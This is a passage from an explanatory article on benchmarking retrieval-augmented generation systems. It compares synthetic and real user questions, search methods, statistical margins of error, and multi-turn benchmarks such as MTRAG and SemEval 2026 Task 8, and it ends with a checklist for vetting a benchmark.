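| Right page among the first five results | 82% to 90% | 53% to 55% |

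One generated question was "What administrative conditions must a student meet to register for the next semester?" Students wrote "Session end date?" or "Timetable?". Class schedules accounted for more than a quarter of the students' questions but only 8.3% of the synthetic set. Internships came up four times as often in the synthetic set as in the students' questions.

The row on answerability matters most for deployment. Almost half of the students' questions needed live data or personal details, or were too vague to match to a page. A question generator that starts from a document cannot produce such questions, so a benchmark built with one never tests whether a system declines, asks for details or sends the student to an office.

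To check whether the synthetic set's larger size explained the gap in retrieval, Kucia and Gawlik drew 1,000 random samples of 165 synthetic questions and scored the best retriever on each. It found the right page for at least 82.4% of the questions in every sample, compared with 52.7% of the students' questions.

Even that 52.7% overstates how well the retriever works. A program that ignored the question and always returned the five most requested pages would have scored 54.5% on the students' questions and 23.3% on the synthetic ones. The comparison is a little unfair, since nobody knows the five most requested pages in advance, but a developer could not tell a working retriever from a list of popular pages by the score alone.

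### A slower search method with no visible benefit

The faculty's chatbot could search by comparing vectors alone or by a hybrid method that adds BM25's word matching. Kucia and Gawlik tested three configurations in two database programs.

| Configuration | Right page in first five, synthetic | Right page in first five, students | Seconds per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChromaDB, vectors only | 82.0% | 52.7% | 0.33 |
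| Qdrant, vectors only | 84.9% | 54.5% | 1.57 |
| Qdrant, hybrid | 89.6% | 52.7% | 2.70 |

A team with only the synthetic questions would choose the hybrid method, which led on every retrieval measure. On the students' questions, it did no better than the fastest configuration and took eight times as long. BM25 can match many words in a long question to the page the question came from, but a question like "Timetable?" has only one word to match.

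The hybrid method's advantage of almost 5 points on synthetic questions did not show up on real ones, though it was still slower. Kucia and Gawlik go further and conclude that the ranking inverts, with vector search ahead on real questions. But vector search found the correct page for 90 questions and the hybrid method for 87, a difference that could easily be chance. The eightfold delay also comes from comparing two different databases. Within Qdrant, the hybrid method took 1.7 times as long.

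The result is not a reason to avoid hybrid search in general. *SEARA* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared 24 retrievers for an assistant that answers employees' questions at the Chinese social media company rednote, and a hybrid retriever did best on 266 real questions. Employees' questions may contain more names and technical terms than students' questions, which would suit BM25. The students may also have written unusually short questions because they were filling in a survey, as Kucia and Gawlik acknowledge.

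*SEARA* also describes a way to run such a comparison when nobody has labelled the gold documents. The program pools all the passages that the competing retrievers return, and a language model marks the relevant ones. Suppose retriever A finds six relevant passages and B finds four, two of which A also found. The pool has eight relevant passages, so A's recall is 6/8 and B's is 4/8. If the collection holds 16 relevant passages, the true figures are 6/16 and 4/16. Both recalls are inflated, but their order and ratio are right. The method assumes that each question has an answer in the collection, so the Warsaw team could not have learned anything about the other half of their questions from this method alone.

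### Whether synthetic questions rank systems correctly

A benchmark with easy questions can still be useful if it puts systems in the right order. Van Elburg, van der Putten and Marx (2025), in *Can we Evaluate RAGs with Synthetic Data?*, tested whether generated questions do this on four collections. Two were the public datasets SQuAD and ASQA (ambiguous questions with long answers). The other two held questions that people had asked chatbots at the software company Pega, one about a product and the other about sales, with answers that experts had corrected. Each collection had 94 to 100 human questions, and GPT-4o wrote 100 more from the same documents. The researchers ranked the same RAG systems on both sets of questions and compared the two orders with Kendall's τ.

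One experiment kept the generator fixed and compared four systems that retrieved one passage, up to five, up to ten, or always ten regardless of how poorly they matched. Agreement was moderate to high on most measures. Averaged over the collections, τ was 0.84 when answers were scored with BLEU, which measures word overlap, and 0.67 with a measure of similarity in meaning. The exception was context precision, which scores whether the useful passages rank near the top, with a τ of only 0.08. One passage was usually enough for synthetic questions but not for most human ones.

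In the other experiment, van Elburg and colleagues kept retrieval fixed and compared five generators: GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3 Haiku and a 7-billion-parameter Llama model. The two rankings often disagreed, and for some measures were partly reversed. They suggest that the synthetic questions were simpler and more specific, which left less room for models to differ, and that GPT-4o may have had an advantage on questions it had written. Faithfulness and answer relevance also gave inconsistent rankings, although neither uses a reference answer, so the wording of the questions alone must affect which model looks best.

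The contrast between the experiments is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak. Four systems make only six pairs, so reversing one pair lowers τ from 1 to 0.67, and a random order would reach 0.67 or better one time in six. The systems in the retrieval experiment were also easier to rank, because they differed mainly in how much text they supplied, and more text usually helped. Five generators of similar quality would be hard to rank consistently even with two sets of human questions. Comparing the rankings from two halves of the human questions would have shown how much disagreement to expect.

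The Warsaw result is compatible with the finding that synthetic questions are reliable for retrieval, because the two studies tested different changes. Van Elburg and colleagues changed how many passages a single vector retriever returned, whereas Kucia and Gawlik changed the search method. Question length affects word matching far more than it affects the right number of passages. A developer can therefore use synthetic questions with some confidence to choose the number of passages, but should use real ones to choose between search methods or models.

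### How much of a ranking is chance

A benchmark is a sample of the questions its builder could have asked, and a different sample would have given a different score. If a model answers a share p of n questions correctly, the 95% interval around its score is approximately:

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

A score of 87% on LIT-RAGBench's 114 questions has a standard error of √(0.87 × 0.13 / 114) = 0.031, so its 95% margin of error is about 6 points either way. For a score of 90% on RGB's 300 English questions, the margin is 3.4 points.

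| Questions | Margin at a score of 90% | Margin at a score of 70% |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | ±8.3 points | ±12.7 points |
| 100 | ±5.9 | ±9.0 |
| 300 | ±3.4 | ±5.2 |
| 1,000 | ±1.9 | ±2.8 |

Halving the margin takes four times as many questions.

These margins make the top of LIT-RAGBench's ranking uncertain. GPT-5's 87% is compatible with anything from 81% to 93%. When the category results are pooled, ten of the fifteen models score between 82% and 87% in English, so the benchmark separates that group from the other five (78% or less) but gives little evidence of the order within it. On RGB's hardest noise test, ChatGPT's 76.0% has a margin of 4.8 points, and Qwen-7B-Chat's 73.7% falls within it. Larger benchmarks have smaller margins. On BrowseComp-Plus's 830 questions the margin is about 3 points, so chance in the choice of questions doesn't explain the gap between the two GPT-5 runs at 78.4%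 and 71.7%.

However, overlapping intervals do not prove that two models are equal. Models tested on the same benchmark answer the same questions, so they can be compared on the questions that only one of them gets right. Suppose one model answers 9 more of 300 questions correctly than another, a lead of 3 points. If only one model is right on 11 of the questions, and the leader gets 10 of those, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 1% of the time. If there are 51 such questions, split 30 to 21, it would occur about a quarter of the time. The published percentages are the same in both cases, so benchmark builders should release the results for each question.

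The formula also assumes that questions are independent. The 89 students supplied 3.6 questions each on average, and questions from the same student are probably similar. Statisticians adjust for this by dividing the number of questions by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of questions per person and ρ measures how similar one person's questions are. If ρ is 0.1, the 322 questions are equivalent to about 255 independent ones.

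A score's margin of error doesn't account for differences between a benchmark's questions and users' questions. The hybrid retriever scored 89.6% on 1,851 synthetic questions, with a margin of error of 1.4 points, but it scored 37 points lower on students' questions.

### Conversations over several turns

A single-question benchmark gives the retriever a complete question. In a conversation, a user might ask who runs Apple and then type "its address?", which is useless as a search query without the earlier question. *MTRAG* (Katsis, Rosenthal and colleagues, 2025) is an IBM benchmark of 110 such conversations, averaging 7.7 turns. The documents are Wikipedia articles, posts from a financial forum, US government pages and a cloud provider's technical documentation. People wrote the conversations by chatting with a working RAG system, correcting its retrieved passages and its reply at each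 turn before asking the next question. Each of the 842 test items is one question with the conversation before it.

The best retriever's top five results contained 89% of the relevant passages for opening questions but only 47% for later ones. Having a language model rewrite questions like "its address?" as full questions raised that retriever's recall over all questions only from 49% to 52%. Missing context can't be the main problem, because the retriever reached just 48% on later questions that made sense alone, against 42% on those that didn't. The question writers were told to bring in new passages as a conversation went on, so their later questions may have been harder to search for.

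Katsis and colleagues also had a program write 200 conversations about the same documents. The synthetic conversations drew on an average of 4.6 different passages each, compared with 16.9 for the human ones, and the program had trouble writing unanswerable questions. Every model tested scored higher on faithfulness in the synthetic conversations, so they appear to make a test easier, as synthetic questions did in Warsaw.

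The models in that study date from 2024, and all struggled to decline when the documents lacked an answer. *MTRAG-UN* (Rosenthal, Katsis and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 open-weight models on 666 new items. DeepSeek-V3 and OpenAI's two GPT-OSS models often declined when they should have, a clear improvement over the earlier models.

The models did badly on underspecified questions, such as one about a fast food chain that the user describes too vaguely to identify. A model should ask which chain the user means or list the likely ones. Instead, the models usually picked one interpretation and answered, although the prompt included an instruction to ask for clarification. Accuracy scores on single-question benchmarks don't reveal this problem because the benchmark builders remove ambiguous questions.

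Rosenthal and colleagues added web pages from banks and telephone companies. The best retriever found 32% of the relevant passages for banking and 39% for telecoms, compared with an average of 52% for the four older collections. Several banks describe their current accounts in nearly the same words, so many passages closely resemble the relevant one. A company with several similar products should expect the same difficulty.

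### The 2026 shared task and its shortcut

In early 2026 IBM's researchers ran a competition on this material at SemEval, an annual series of shared tasks in language processing. Teams could enter retrieval alone, answering from supplied passages, or the full pipeline. The two answering tasks were scored by the harmonic mean of three measures: overlap with the reference answer and passages, an LLM judge's comparison with the reference, and RAGAS faithfulness. IBM's *MTRAGEval* page lists results for nine models from 2024 as a guide. On the full pipeline, seven of them scored between 0.51 and 0.53 but ranked anywhere from second to sixth. IBM warns that models with close scores can rank far apart.

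According to *Sifei at SemEval-2026 Task 8* (2026), the task's organisers scored retrieval only on the answerable questions. A high retrieval score therefore doesn't show how a system behaves when the collection lacks the answer.

*RaguTeam at SemEval-2026 Task 8* (Bondarenko, Derunets and colleagues, 2026) describes the system that finished first among 26 teams in the part of the task that supplied the passages. Seven language models each wrote an answer, and GPT-4o-mini chose the one the passages supported best. The system scored 0.783, against 0.639 for the strongest baseline.

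Bondarenko and colleagues also reported a flaw in the test that had helped their score. All 97 unanswerable questions, 19% of the test, came with no passages. Their program replied "I don't have an answer" whenever it received no passages, which earned it full marks on those questions. In a working product, a search nearly always returns something, so this rule would be of little use. The researchers recommend adding distractors to the unanswerable questions, as RGB and LIT-RAGBench do.

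The team argues that the shortcut does not explain the system's success, because the system also beat the best single model on answerable questions. But it scored 0.785 to the model's 0.782 on those 285 questions, a difference too small to mean anything, and the single model did better on the 78 underspecified questions. By the team's own judge, the system led that model by about 0.07 over the whole test, so most of the lead must come from the unanswerable questions, with perhaps some from the 47 that the passages answered in part.

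The selection method may also have raised the score, because the team chose answers for faithfulness, one of the three things the organisers measured. The chosen answers scored 0.98 for faithfulness with the team's own judge and 0.93 with the organisers' judges. A company that copied the system would pay to run seven models and a judge on every question, and would gain less than it would expect from the leaderboard.

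### Collections that change, and pages that are not plain text

Most question-answering benchmarks use a fixed set of documents, while a company edits its files every day. Half of the students' questions in Warsaw were unanswerable, some of them because they asked about things missing from the saved copy of the website. RAGPerf and DeclineCraft each address part of this problem, but neither shows how often a system repeats a rule that has since changed. RETECO, a SemEval task planned for 2027, will test retrieval where the right document depends on time or on the conversation so far, according to ACL's *First Call for Participation*.

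A developer can test whether a system's answers change with its documents by adapting a 2020 experiment on world leaders, in which Lewis, Perez and colleagues swapped one year's index for another. The developer saves copies of the collection from two different months, lists the facts that differ, and asks the system the same questions with each copy. The system should give the old answer with the old copy and the new answer with the new one. A third run, with both versions of a page in the index, shows whether the system answers from the current one. This run is closer to what happens when nobody deletes old files.

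A system that uses scanned contracts, charts or photographs must also turn them into something it can search. RGB, CRAG and MTRAG do not test this step because they supply text. LIT-RAGBench includes tables, but as HTML, Markdown or CSV, so it does not test whether software can read a table from a page. A model that handles merged cells well in HTML may still fail in use if a scanner has split a merged cell in two. Bondarenko and colleagues note that multimodal RAG, which searches text, images and tables together, has become a separate line of research. Text-only benchmarks do not measure how well a system does this.

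The easiest check is to take 50 questions whose answers are in tables, charts or scans and run them twice, once with the original files and once with the relevant content typed out by hand. If accuracy is much higher with the typed version, the problem is in reading the pages, and a better generator will not help much.

### Checking a benchmark before relying on it

Kucia and Gawlik recommend collecting 50 to 100 real questions before choosing a system. That is enough to notice a 30-point drop but not to distinguish two retrievers with similar scores, because even with 100 questions and a score near 55%, the margin of error is almost 10 points. The following procedure uses such a set first to judge the benchmark and then to test the shortlisted systems.

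1. Find out what the score covers: the generator with documents already chosen, the retriever, or the whole system, and whether agents ran their own searches.
2. Read 20 of the benchmark's questions beside 20 real ones. Compare their length, their subjects, and how many a single page could answer.
3. Look for a run without documents. If the model scores well in it, knowledge leakage is inflating the result.
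4. Look at the unanswerable questions. They should come with plausible distractors, and the benchmark should also report how often models decline answerable ones.
5. Calculate the margin of error from the number of questions, and treat models inside it as tied unless results for each question show otherwise.
6. Find out who graded the answers. If an LLM judge did, mark 30 of its verdicts by hand.
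7. Run the two or three best candidates on the real questions, with the company's own documents, and record the delay and cost as well as the accuracy. Include follow-up questions, and questions the system should decline or pass to a person.
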